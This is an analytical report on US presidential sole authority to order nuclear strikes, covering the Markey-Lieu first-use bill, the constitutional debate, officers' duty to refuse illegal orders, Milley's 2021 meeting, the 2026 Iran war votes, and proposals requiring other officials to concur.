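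Nixon resigned in 1974 without giving an order that would have tested the instruction. House hearings in 1976 examined the president's power but did not produce a law. Milley's conduct in January 2021 revived the argument about what an official may do when he distrusts a president.

### What the presidents made of it

Since the controls stop below the president, much depends on what presidents are like. Kos and Rebecca Davis Gibbons studied 14 presidents across 15 administrations, from Truman to Biden, in a November 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They asked what each president knew about nuclear weapons before taking office, what he thought the weapons were good for, whether he considered using them, what he thought of the command system and his sole authority, and whether there were any security lapses.

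Most presidents were horrified by the war plans. Eisenhower said that one briefing "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Nixon was visibly shaken by his briefing, in which the smallest attack option used 1,750 nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter, who unlike most presidents took part in a nuclear war game, in 1977, said that the horror of nuclear war was constantly on his mind.

One president after another asked for smaller attack options, and the military was slow to supply them. Nixon formally ordered limited options in January 1974, but the war plan issued two years later contained none. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, recalled that when civilians in the defence secretary's office asked for details of the plan, they were told they had "no need to know", the same phrase Hering had heard. Miller's team could not compare the plans with what presidents had asked for until 1985, when his office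 took over responsibility for targeting. Subordinates could therefore constrain a president, but they made it harder for him to order a small attack and did nothing to stop him ordering an enormous one.

Kos and Gibbons also found that presidents tried to avoid using the weapons, even while threatening to use them. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended a surprise bombing attack on the Soviet missile sites, but Kennedy chose a blockade instead. This is good evidence that a president can be more cautious than his generals. It is weaker evidence for sole authority, because a rule requiring a second person's agreement could have stopped Kennedy from attacking but could not have forced him to attack.

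The study suggests that having sole responsibility for the decision makes presidents more sober about it, and may have strengthened the norm against first use. This is plausible, but every president in the sample had sole authority, so there is no comparison group of presidents who shared the decision. Much of the evidence also comes from diaries, memoirs and aides' recollections, in which presidents have good reason to sound grave.

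Even presidents who were horrified by nuclear weapons were sometimes willing to consider using them. Nixon said after leaving office that he had considered it four times, once over border disputes involving China. China already had nuclear weapons by then, which is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that no president has seriously contemplated first use against a nuclear-armed state.

The larger problem is that the study contains no case of a president giving a reckless order, so it cannot show whether anyone would have stopped one. Fourteen people are also too few to show that such an order is very unlikely. Suppose each president independently had a one-in-twenty chance of giving one. The chance that none of the fourteen would do so is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent.

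## Congress, the generals and the first-strike question, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, a group of Democrats in Congress has been trying to end the president's sole authority to start a nuclear war. Their bill, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, would let the president respond to a nuclear attack but would require Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in September 2016, when Barack Obama was president. Lieu has reintroduced it in every Congress since, but it has never got out of committee.

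### What the bill would do

The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), bars spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and the declaration expressly authorises the strike. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, and the authorisations for the use of force it has passed instead, such as the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, would not meet this requirement.

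The bill counts any nuclear attack on an enemy as a first-use strike unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. The allies are those listed in arms-export law, including the NATO members, Japan and South Korea.

The sponsors originally left that judgement to the president. *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017), a Congressional Research Service memorandum, analysed the 2016 and 2017 text, which counted a strike as first use unless the president determined that the enemy had launched first. A president set on attacking could have met that test by announcing that the enemy had fired. The 2025 text closes this loophole by leaving the determination to two other officials, but this also makes the bill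 stricter than its title suggests. If either official is dead, unreachable or unconvinced, a reply to a real nuclear attack would legally be a first strike and would need a declaration of war. This could easily happen, since Blair reported that senior advisers had sometimes failed to join the emergency conference in time.

The bill would therefore require the two officials to agree only that an attack had taken place, not that striking back was wise. The president could still dismiss a defence secretary who refused to agree, though finding a replacement during an attack would be difficult.

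The bill is also unclear about missiles in flight. The older text covered an enemy that had "first launched a nuclear strike", which plainly includes missiles on their way. A missile ten minutes from Washington may not count as a strike that "has been" made. If it does not, the bill would outlaw launch on warning as well as first use, and a president would have to wait for the missiles to hit before retaliating. Senator William Fulbright's similar proposal in 1972 avoided this problem by making an exception for "an irrevocable launch of nuclear weapons".

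The new wording has another gap. The 2017 version required the target to have struck first, but the 2025 version requires only that someone has struck the United States or an ally. Read literally, it would let the president use nuclear weapons against North Korea after a confirmed Russian strike on Poland. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the sponsors want to stop presidents from starting nuclear wars.

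The bill's other restrictions are deliberate. It would forbid a nuclear response to a conventional invasion or a biological attack, however severe, until Congress had declared war. Some of its critics' best legal arguments concern these cases.

### Ten years in committee

The House version has had the same number, H.R. 669, since 2017. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records that the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 versions died in committee. Lieu introduced the fifth on 23 January 2025, a day after Markey introduced its Senate counterpart, S. 192, with Jeff Merkley, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen, Peter Welch, Bernie Sanders and Ron Wyden. Markey also drafted the same text as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2026. In the summer of 2026, the bill-tracking sites PolicySoup and Modern Action still listed both bills as in committee.

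One reason for this record is that the bill has almost no Republican support. The 2023 House version had 30 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.R.669*. Markey and Lieu deny any partisan purpose. In a letter to Joe Biden, released by Senator Markey's office (2024) five weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, they pointed out that they had first introduced the bill under Obama, and they asked Biden to adopt its rule as policy. Biden left office without doing so, but the policy would have had little effect because Trump could have withdrawn it on his first day.

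The public is more worried than Congress. In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president having sole authority to authorise the use of nuclear weapons (El Baz, *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority*). The figure was 73 per cent among Republicans, 65 per cent among independents and 48 per cent among Democrats. El Baz suggests that Democrats were less worried because Biden was president, and that the pattern might reverse under a Republican.

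If she is right, part of the 61 per cent reflects dislike of a particular president, which may explain why it has not led to pressure for a law. People also did not single out Congress as the right check. Seventy per cent wanted it to have a great deal or a fair amount of influence over nuclear policy, but 71 per cent said the same of the president and 77 per cent of military leaders.

The sponsors have an alleged example of the danger. Senator Markey's office (2023) cites aides who said that after North Korea shot down an American military plane in April 1969, a drunk Richard Nixon ordered a nuclear strike and his subordinates disregarded the order. If this happened, it is the kind of reckless order that Kos and Gibbons did not find in their study of 14 presidents. The allegation suggests that a president may give such an order, but also that people around him may quietly ignore it, as defenders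 of the present system expect.

### Whether Congress may do this

Lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows Congress to pass such a law. Most start from a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. When Congress has forbidden the action, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can go ahead only if the Constitution gives that decision to him alone.

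No statute now forbids first use, and Mulligan notes that the Atomic Energy Act arguably authorises it. The bill would move the president from a strong legal position to the weakest one, in which he would have to show that the decision to use a nuclear weapon is his alone.

The president's best argument is that choosing weapons is part of commanding a war. Most scholars accept that Congress cannot take over battlefield decisions, such as whether to move a unit from one hill to another. Robert Turner, a legal scholar, argues that Congress also cannot tell the president which weapon in the existing arsenal to use against an armed enemy, at least when the country is defending itself. Presidents have their strongest claim in defence. In the Civil War the Supreme Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, and held that a president whose country is attacked must "resist force by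 force" without waiting for Congress. The bill would limit how a president could resist a non-nuclear attack. But Lincoln acted before Congress had spoken, so the Court did not decide whether a president could impose a blockade that Congress had forbidden.

Congress's best argument is that it did not have to give the president nuclear weapons at all. The Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both forces. Some scholars reason that if Congress can refuse to build a weapon, it can also build one on the condition that the president does not use it first. In 1972, Senator Jacob Javits agreed that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but he was unsure whether it could instruct the president on how to use one already there.

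The case law favours Congress slightly. In 1804 the Supreme Court ruled that the seizure of a ship had gone beyond what Congress allowed, even though the president might have had the power to order it if Congress had said nothing. Mulligan found no case in which a court struck down a statute for intruding on the president's power to conduct military operations. However, the early cases concerned which ships the navy could seize, not limits on weapons.

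Congress has a strong case when a nuclear strike would begin a war, because the president would then be making a decision that the Constitution gives to Congress. The president has a stronger case when American troops are already fighting and losing. The bill treats these situations alike, so a court could uphold it in the first and reject it in the second.

The 2025 sponsors may have strengthened their legal case by turning the prohibition into a ban on spending, since Congress has several times ended military operations by cutting off funding. But Congress cannot use its spending power to take away powers that belong solely to another branch, so the new wording does not settle the dispute. Mulligan concludes that there is "no clear answer". The Senate did not settle the question either when it rejected Fulbright's amendment 68 to 10, after a debate mostly about policy.

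The courts may never resolve this. Judges have usually dismissed lawsuits over war powers without ruling on the merits, either because the plaintiff lacked standing or because the question was political. If a president ordered an illegal first strike, the missiles would land long before a court could rule. In practice, the officers who received the order would have to decide whether it was lawful.

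### What an officer can refuse

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee put this problem to Robert Kehler, a retired commander of Strategic Command, on 14 November 2017, in the first congressional hearing on the subject since 1976. Trump had spent months exchanging threats with North Korea, and the committee's Republican chairman, Bob Corker, had publicly worried about where they might lead. Kehler testified that the armed forces must follow legal orders and refuse illegal ones. If he had doubts about an order, he said, he would raise them and not proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

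Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official who also testified, was more definite. He said that if the commander refused to carry out the order, the president could tell the defence secretary to order the commander to do it. If that failed, there would be a new commander or a new defence secretary.

Four days later, General John Hyten, the serving head of Strategic Command, said at a security conference in Halifax, Canada, that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. He expected the president to ask what would be legal, and the two of them would then work out other options. Hyten added that an officer who carried out an unlawful order could spend the rest of his life in prison.

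Hyten's remarks were more reassuring about him than about the system. On Blair's account, a launch order reaches the crews without passing through Strategic Command, so the conversation Hyten described would take place only if the president chose to have it.

The duty to refuse illegal orders is also a narrow check on the president. A small nuclear weapon used on a bunker in an empty desert might satisfy the law of armed conflict and still start a nuclear war. Lawyers have already reviewed the strike options in the president's black book, so an officer who called one of them illegal would have to explain what had changed. Military law presumes that an order is lawful, so officers disobey at their own risk unless the order is plainly criminal. Believing that the president is angry, drunk or misinformed is not a legal ground to refuse.

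A safety chief at an AI company would be in a similar position if she could refuse only illegal releases. Releasing a dangerous model may be legal, and she would usually object that it was unwise.

The first-use bill would make it much easier for the officer to judge whether a first strike was legal. He would only have to know whether Congress had declared war and authorised the strike, and whether two named officials had confirmed a nuclear attack. Markey and Lieu told Biden that their rule would give the military "clear directives", which may be the best practical argument for it. It would help the officers in the war room and at Strategic Command, who could check these facts, but not the crews, who see only a coded message. The bill also leaves the launch procedure unchanged. A valid code would still release the weapons, so the law would work only if somebody in the war room was willing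 to obey it and disobey the president.

The bill's findings offer little support to an officer who might refuse a launch order. They describe a presidential order to use nuclear weapons as one that officers "must carry out" in accordance with their obligations under military law. The sponsors presumably wanted to show how much power the president has now, but they left out the duty to refuse that Kehler and Hyten relied on.

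### Milley's meeting

On 8 January 2021, two days after a mob attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, tried to make sure someone would question a nuclear strike order from Trump. According to Markey and Lieu's letter, he ordered his staff to come to him if they received one. The story comes from *Peril*, a 2021 book by journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. In their account, Milley gathered the officers in charge of the war room, went over the launch procedure, told them he was part of it and asked each to confirm that they understood.

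Milley described a more ordinary meeting when he answered questions from Congress that September, in testimony and a memorandum. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had telephoned him because she feared what Trump might do. Milley told her that only the president could order a launch but that he did not carry it out alone, and that Milley himself was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He then held a short meeting to refresh his staff on the procedures and told the acting defence secretary about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to put himself in the chain of command, and wrote that his job was to make sure the president was fully informed.

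Critics thought Milley had done much more than remind officers of the launch procedure. Senator Marco Rubio called on Biden to dismiss him. Alexander Vindman, a retired Army officer who had testified against Trump in the first impeachment inquiry, said that if the reports were true, Milley had usurped civilian authority and should resign. They also objected to calls in which Milley had assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack. Biden said he had full confidence in Milley. Milley's defenders argued that the procedure already provided for the chairman's advice, so he had only reminded officers to follow it.

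The disagreement is about what the officers would have done if Trump had given an order without Milley on the line. The meeting changed nothing if they would have gone ahead, but if they would have waited for him, Milley had given himself a veto, as James Schlesinger may have done in 1974. Nobody outside that room can be sure what the officers understood, and a reminder from the country's highest-ranking officer can easily sound like an instruction.

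Markey and Lieu conclude that if both men felt they had to break the rules, the rules must change. Their critics could accept that and still condemn Milley. A general who secretly decides which presidential orders need his approval is a different kind of danger, because voters cannot remove him and Congress may not know what he has done. The Markey-Lieu bill would at least have elected officials decide on first use, publicly and in advance. Other bills, such as Representative Scott Peters's *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, would instead require named officials to certify the order.

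In April 2026, a retired CIA analyst named Larry Johnson claimed on a podcast that the current chairman, General Dan Caine, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes during a meeting about Iran. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes* (2026), nobody has verified the story and the White House called it false.

### The war with Iran

The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026 without authorisation from Congress. The votes that followed were on whether to fight at all, not on nuclear bills, but they showed how a president and his armed forces respond when Congress tries to stop a war.

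Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into combat without approval must withdraw them after 60 days. On 1 May the administration told Congress that the use of force had ended. Jewish Insider's *Swing-district Republican introduces war authorization to limit Iran operations* (2026) quotes the office of Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman from Michigan, as saying that operations "are ongoing". Barrett proposed to authorise the war retroactively, with a deadline and a ban on sustained ground combat. The legal time limit had failed to force a decision because the president was the one who reported whether the war was still going on.

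On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to end the war. *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* (Murray, 2026) reports that it was the first time both chambers had voted to do so. Trump ignored them. The measure was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature and lacks the force of law. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, nevertheless argue that he disregarded the constitutional limits on war by defying Congress. They may be right that the war was unlawful, but if so, that was because Congress had never authorised it, and the resolution added only a clear statement of disapproval.

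Some members wanted to go to court. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, filed a resolution that would require the speaker to sue, according to Common Dreams' *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue*. Campaigners were still urging Congress to sue in September. The speaker, a Republican, said he had nothing to do with how the war was run, according to Common Dreams' *We Are in a Constitutional Crisis* (2026). Mulligan's survey of earlier cases suggests that a court might have declined to rule even if Congress had sued.

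The House voted again to end the war on 23 July, by 214 to 208, and on 15 September, by 220 to 204 with seven Republicans in favour, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* (2026). A similar measure failed in the Senate by 47 to 49 in July, and House-passed resolutions failed there by 49 to 50 on 24 September and by 48 to 51 on 19 November. By the November vote, Republicans had lost both chambers in the midterm elections, partly because of the war. Two Republican senators who had each supported one of the earlier resolutions still voted no, according to Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*.

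American forces kept fighting throughout. Their officers evidently did not think that a vote by both chambers had made their orders illegal, and they were probably right. The first-use bill's sponsors say that a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war would already violate the Constitution. The Iran war suggests that officers will not refuse such a strike on that ground until Congress puts it into a statute.

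The resolutions would also have left the president considerable discretion to use force. The one the House passed in September would have allowed him to protect the United States or its allies from imminent attack, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Nunn, Miller-Meeks break with party on Trump's war powers in Iran* (2026). The resolution did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional weapons, so a president who judged that an Iranian attack was imminent could have invoked the exception to use either.

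This mattered more as Trump's threats grew. On 8 June he told Iran that the United States had "the ultimate alternative", which he hoped never to use again. In September he asked at the United Nations whether he should annihilate the Islamic Republic. On 15 October he said that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran. Two weeks later, more than 200 civil society groups asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorise nuclear use there. In a statement that appears in Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, they argued that one promise could not outweigh a string of threats from a president who often changed course. Trump may have meant his threats only as pressure on Iran, but he could easily go back on his promise, and the law would not stop him.

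By early December, Senate Democrats Tim Kaine, Tammy Duckworth and Jeff Merkley had proposed barring the Pentagon from spending money on force against Iran without authorisation. They hoped to attach the ban to a bill that Congress had to pass by 11 December to keep the government open. The ban covers force of every kind, so it would also rule out an unprovoked nuclear attack on Iran. But Fakti's *Senate Democrats Seek to Halt Funding for War with Iran* (2026) lists an exception for responding to an attack on the United States or its troops abroad. Iranian drones have killed American soldiers, so a president could try to use this exception to justify a nuclear response. The first-use bill would forbid that response unless Iran's attack had been nuclear.

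Republicans told reporters that the funding ban could not pass as written, though some were open to a compromise. Lisa Murkowski, who had voted to end the war, wanted wording that would leave the president free to act in defence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ديمقراطيون يسعون إلى قطع تمويل الحرب على إيران* (2026).

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. S. 192 and H.R. 669 will lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, this time with friendlier committee chairs and a real chance of a hearing. But Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, points out that Democrats will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and will be far short of the number needed to override a veto. He was writing about the war, but the same vote thresholds apply to a nuclear bill. Unless many Republicans change their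 minds, a law limiting the president's power to start a nuclear war would need the president's own signature.

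## Proposals to require other officials to agree, 1970s to 2026

The first-use bill would make a president ask all of Congress before starting a nuclear war. Since the 1970s, other reformers have proposed that the president ask far fewer people, from a committee of congressional leaders down to a single cabinet member. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, compares these proposals with the case for one decider. The paper starts from two specialist terms: positive control, the power to order a nuclear attack, and negative control, which keeps everyone else from using the weapons on their own authority. A concurrence rule falls between the two because the second official could stop an attack but not start one. Such a rule therefore adds no new way for a nuclear war to begin, unlike Eisenhower's predelegation.

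Wellerstein finds four arguments for leaving the decision to one person. One is speed, which matters mainly for retaliation. A related worry is that an enemy could paralyse the United States by killing one of the people who must agree, or might expect them to hesitate. Wellerstein answers that the requirement to agree could lapse in specified emergencies, leaving the president to decide alone. Killing the second official would then remove a restraint on the president and gain the enemy nothing.

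Others believe that only one person can make such a grave decision, much as Plato argued that a ship needs one captain. Wellerstein points out that Plato used the same argument for giving a state a dictator. But Wellerstein considers the size of the group a serious issue, since a small group may work better but is more prone to groupthink, while each member of a large group may leave the responsibility to the others.

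The remaining argument, that civilians must control the weapons, is equally consistent with requiring two civilians to agree. It also counts against relying on a general to refuse a mad order, as some people who accept the present system do, because that amounts to an informal military veto. Wellerstein asks them, "why not formalize it?" The rules should state who, if anyone, can stop the president, so that officers know.

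### A committee of Congress

In February 1972 Representative Ron Dellums introduced a resolution that would have required Congress to authorise any first use of nuclear weapons. Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, came to favour a body smaller than Congress. In 1975 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, threatened to use nuclear weapons first if North Korea attacked the South. The federation responded by describing a bill to create a committee of Congress that the president would consult during hostilities, but nobody introduced it.

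The House held hearings on the first use of nuclear weapons in March 1976, but no law followed. To help members judge the first-use bills then pending, Clement Zablocki, who chaired a subcommittee on international security, had asked for a study, which appeared as the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (1975). The hearing record was published as the House Committee on International Relations' *First use of nuclear weapons* (1976). In a contribution quoted in Lewis and Tertrais's *The Finger on the Button* (2019), the political scientist George Quester wondered whether the country had "perhaps left the President too uncontrolled" while it was balancing deterrence against control of the military.

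Stone (1984) returned to the idea in *Common Ground* and called the body a Nuclear Planning Committee. By Wellerstein's list, its fourteen members would have been the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on the committees for the armed services, foreign affairs and atomic energy. A president would have needed approval from a majority of them to use nuclear weapons first in an undeclared conventional war, and first use without it would have been illegal. If another country had already used nuclear weapons, the president could have responded in kind without anyone's approval.

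Stone answered the objection about delay by considering the war American planners expected, a Soviet attack on Western Europe with tanks and artillery. He wrote that no conventional war is lost in minutes, and that the nuclear weapons based in Europe would take hours to release anyway. In 1973 Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of state, had testified that it was unrealistic to expect those weapons to be overrun, destroyed or used within two days. Stone's argument is convincing for a conventional attack, but he did not aim it at pre-emptive strikes, when a president is most likely to hurry.

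He also explained why a president might obey such a law even though nobody could enforce it in time. No president would use nuclear weapons first if he expected the nation to be destroyed. He would be hoping to survive a limited war, and could then be held accountable for what he had done. His subordinates, who swear an oath to the Constitution and not to the president, might also refuse a plainly illegal order.

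The constitutional objection is harder to answer for a committee than for Congress as a whole. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not give itself the power to cancel executive decisions without passing a law. A committee that could block a nuclear strike looks like a smaller version of the same arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) records a conference in Virginia where constitutional lawyers debated Stone's statute. The legal article *First use of nuclear weapons* concludes that neither the 1983 ruling nor the Constitution rules out the committee.

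Stone found a precedent in George Washington's commission of 1775, which made him commander-in-chief but required him to follow orders from the Continental Congress "or a committee of Congress". That Congress had no separate executive to share power with, which weakens the precedent. Singh (2018) adds in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* that the early Congress had an express power to direct the operations of the armed forces, which the framers deliberately left out of the Constitution in 1787.

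Wellerstein also thinks a vote of so many people would be unwieldy, and that merely asking for it could set off an international crisis. He suspects that Dellums, Stone and the sponsors of the present first-use bill did not expect Congress ever to say yes, so their proposals amounted to a ban on first use under another name. Stone came close to admitting this when he invited opponents of all first use to treat his committee as a "way station". A later analysis of Stone's plan, which Wellerstein cites, made the opposite complaint, that members of Congress are often more warlike than the president. Both criticisms could be right about different wars, but the second is more worrying for a safeguard, because a belligerent committee would give a reckless president political cover.

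### The defence secretary and the attorney general

The idea of requiring other officials to agree to a launch returned under Donald Trump. After the Senate hearing of November 2017, Bob Corker, the committee's chairman, told reporters that he did "not see a legislative solution today", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A few days later, *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman 2017) proposed a legislative solution that gave Congress no part in the launch decision.

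Betts and Waxman, two Columbia University professors, would have the defence secretary certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first really came from the president, and the attorney general certify that it was legal. Either could name someone to act in their place, which reduces the risk that nobody can be reached. Without both certifications, the order would not be valid. The rule would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack", so they thought complaints about delay were misplaced.

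They wanted to keep officers from carrying out a strike that a president had ordered without proper advice, and from refusing one that sensible officials considered necessary. Requiring certificates would give the officers a legal ground to disobey if either was missing and reassurance if both were present. It would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to insert a false order into the system. Singh compares a ban on first use, congressional approval, the present system and agreement within the executive, and prefers the last for similar reasons. He adds that presidents might welcome someone to share the burden with.

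The exemption for enemy attack needs a sharper definition. Knight-Boyle asks how officials would decide whether it applied, and fears that arguing over this could slow down a launch. The difficulty is minor when radar shows hundreds of incoming missiles, but major if "enemy attack" includes a conventional attack, because the certificates would then no longer be required in the wars in which a president is most likely to consider first use.

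A larger weakness is that neither official would judge whether the strike was wise. Singh accepts that both might certify an order they thought foolish. The legal test is also less demanding in war than in peace. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if shown to save 170 million Americans.

However, this narrow test makes the proposal easier to defend in court. Critics say a second signature would take away part of the president's power as commander-in-chief. Betts and Waxman reply that it only ensures that his commands are properly carried out, and Singh argues that an official who confirms an order's source or legality does not share in the decision. That reply would fail if the defence secretary could refuse because the strike was a bad idea, so reformers have to choose between a check that might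 survive a legal challenge and one that would let an official stop an unwise war.

Knight-Boyle also objects that unelected officials would gain an effective veto over an elected president. But defenders of the present system expect officers to stop a mad order, and those officers are also unelected and would have to act without any rule for when to refuse. The Senate at least confirms the two cabinet members. The objection matters less for first use, because a refusal leaves the president free to fight with every non-nuclear weapon. It matters more in retaliation, where a single appointee could prevent any nuclear response to a nuclear attack.

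### When the president can replace whoever refuses

An official whom the president can fire may not keep a veto for long. In October 1973, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre, Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, then dismissed Cox.

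Singh applies this to a launch order that the attorney general will not certify. He thinks the precedent supports a concurrence rule, because the crisis damaged Nixon beyond repair and the prospect of another should make a president hesitate. He writes that a political massacre would be "infinitely preferable to a nuclear one". But Nixon stayed in office for almost ten months afterwards, and a nuclear war would start before a scandal could develop. Singh himself cites research by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino which found that most Americans would support a nuclear attack that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if the alternative was heavy American losses in a ground war. A president who had seen those results might not expect much political damage.

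An example with invented figures shows how much it matters whether the president can replace co-signers who refuse. Suppose each co-signer judges independently and wrongly approves a bad order 20 per cent of the time. If two co-signers must approve the order and the president cannot dismiss them, it gets through 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the time. If only one must approve it, but the president can replace whoever refuses up to three times, the order fails only if four people in a row refuse it. It therefore gets through 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, of the time.

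If there were two co-signers and the president could replace each of them three times, about 35 per cent of bad orders would succeed. Even these figures are too low, because they assume that replacements are as independent as the first person, and Singh expects presidents to fill the posts with loyalists. If each replacement for the single co-signer had a 50 per cent chance of approving, about 90 per cent of bad orders would succeed. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company whose director can dismiss the head of safety and appoint another.

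Co-signers can also wrongly refuse sound orders. If each does so 5 per cent of the time, two of them block 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent, of sound orders. This is a serious drawback for retaliation, because a wrongful refusal could leave an attack unanswered. If co-signers refused an order for first use, the president could return with better evidence or use conventional forces, but refusing a sound order just before an enemy launch could still lead to many deaths.

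Replacing an official who refuses to agree takes time, and more people learn about the order. In a first strike, the main benefit of requiring agreement from an official the president can replace might be an extra hour of argument.

### The vice president and the Speaker

Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, whom Wellerstein describes as members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, proposed that the vice president and the Speaker of the House both have to agree before the military carried out a launch order. The president cannot dismiss either official, and they are normally next in line for the presidency. If nobody could reach them within a reasonable time in a crisis, the president could decide alone.

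In February 2021, more than 30 House Democrats, led by Jimmy Panetta and Ted Lieu, wrote to Joe Biden asking him to ensure that no single person could launch nuclear weapons. The first option they listed was to require the agreement of the same two officials (The Washington Times, 2021). According to TheBlaze, another option was to require the two certificates proposed by Betts and Waxman, along with the agreement of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the secretary of state, or both. The chairman would be an awkward choice, since giving a general a formal veto over the president would weaken the civilian control that sole authority is supposed to protect.

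The vice president and the Speaker are both elected, which avoids the objection about unelected officials. The vice president is less independent, usually owing the job to the president. The Speaker answers to the House and may lead the opposing party, so a real refusal is more likely, but the president can also more easily dismiss it as partisan. If the officials deadlocked under a first-use rule, there would be no nuclear strike, which is the safer outcome in most cases. The Speaker's vote would raise the same constitutional problem as Stone's committee, because a member of Congress would be taking part in a military decision.

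The fallback in the Gronlund plan makes sense for retaliation but would weaken a rule on first use. A president could give the order while the Speaker was on an aeroplane, or report that the calls had gone unanswered. NATO's promise to consult "if time permits" has the same flaw. Neither exception is needed for first use, because a president who is starting a war can wait until the other officials or allies can be reached.

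The Arms Control Association describes a milder option, in which the president would have to discuss the decision with senior advisers but could ignore their advice. That would make the emergency conference, which is now only customary, mandatory. It might stop a president who gave the order in anger, but not one who had made up his mind. The same survey calls a proposal to involve the Supreme Court one of the "more ludicrous ideas".

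Republicans Liz Cheney, Mike Rogers and Michael Turner immediately responded to the 2021 letter, saying that its proposals would leave Americans vulnerable, "destabilize the nuclear balance" and shake allies' confidence in American protection, the Washington Examiner reported. The first objection is fair if the rule covers retaliation, since officers would have only a few minutes to find two more politicians. It mostly doesn't apply if the rule is limited to first use.

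The objection about allies is harder to answer, because it is mainly about first use. American and NATO doctrine has always kept open the threat of a nuclear response to a conventional invasion. An ally that depends on this threat might reasonably worry that a second official would refuse to risk an American city for a European one. But a president who decides alone could also refuse, and allies might even find an agreement between two leaders more dependable than one president's word.

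Singh gives the example of James Baker, the secretary of state, who warned Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War that the United States might answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. The administration had already ruled this out in private, but the Iraqis could not have known that. Analysts disagree about whether the warning had any effect. Baker could have given the same warning under a private concurrence rule, but under the first-use bill it would not have been credible without a public vote in Congress.

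### How other countries divide the decision

Other nuclear states offer some evidence on whether deterrence needs a single decision-maker, though they keep most details secret. "Almost all countries claim to have some variant of the two-person rule," according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The phrase can mislead because, as Lewis and Tertrais found, it covers several arrangements. Two people may each have to turn a key or enter part of a code, a second official may have to confirm that an order is genuine, or separate orders may have to reach the people in charge of missiles and those in charge of warheads. Someone who holds half a code may be physically able to block an attack without a legal right to refuse.

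The table combines the accounts of Wellerstein and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which do not always agree.

| Country | Who apparently decides | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | At least two of the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff | Whether the president must be one of them, and whether all three must agree |
| France | The president, with a senior military aide who reportedly holds half the code | Whether the aide's agreement is a real veto, and whether he could start the process himself |
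| Britain | The prime minister | Whether defence officials could appeal to the monarch against a wrongful order |
| China | The Central Military Commission, or perhaps its chair alone | Whether recent reforms have changed the procedure |
| India | The prime minister, as head of a political council | Whether the rest of the council must agree |
| Pakistan | A council headed by the prime minister | Whether it must reach consensus or the prime minister can decide alone |

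Russia is the most useful comparison because its forces face the same short flight times as America's, yet it apparently still requires more than one person to approve a launch. Some experts think that even more people would take part if Russia used the weapons first. American planners show no sign of doubting Russia's ability to retaliate because of this requirement. The example weakens the claim that a second approval must undermine deterrence, but it provides little evidence about whether either of the other two officials would ever refuse, since the Russian president appoints them both.

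Accounts of the British system conflict most sharply. The Union of Concerned Scientists says officials who think an order wrongful can lawfully appeal to the monarch, and Parliament could bring down the prime minister with a vote of no confidence. Wellerstein says Britain has worked to ensure that nobody in the military has discretion once the order arrives. Both accounts may be formally correct, but neither an appeal nor a vote would stop an order that crews were already carrying out.

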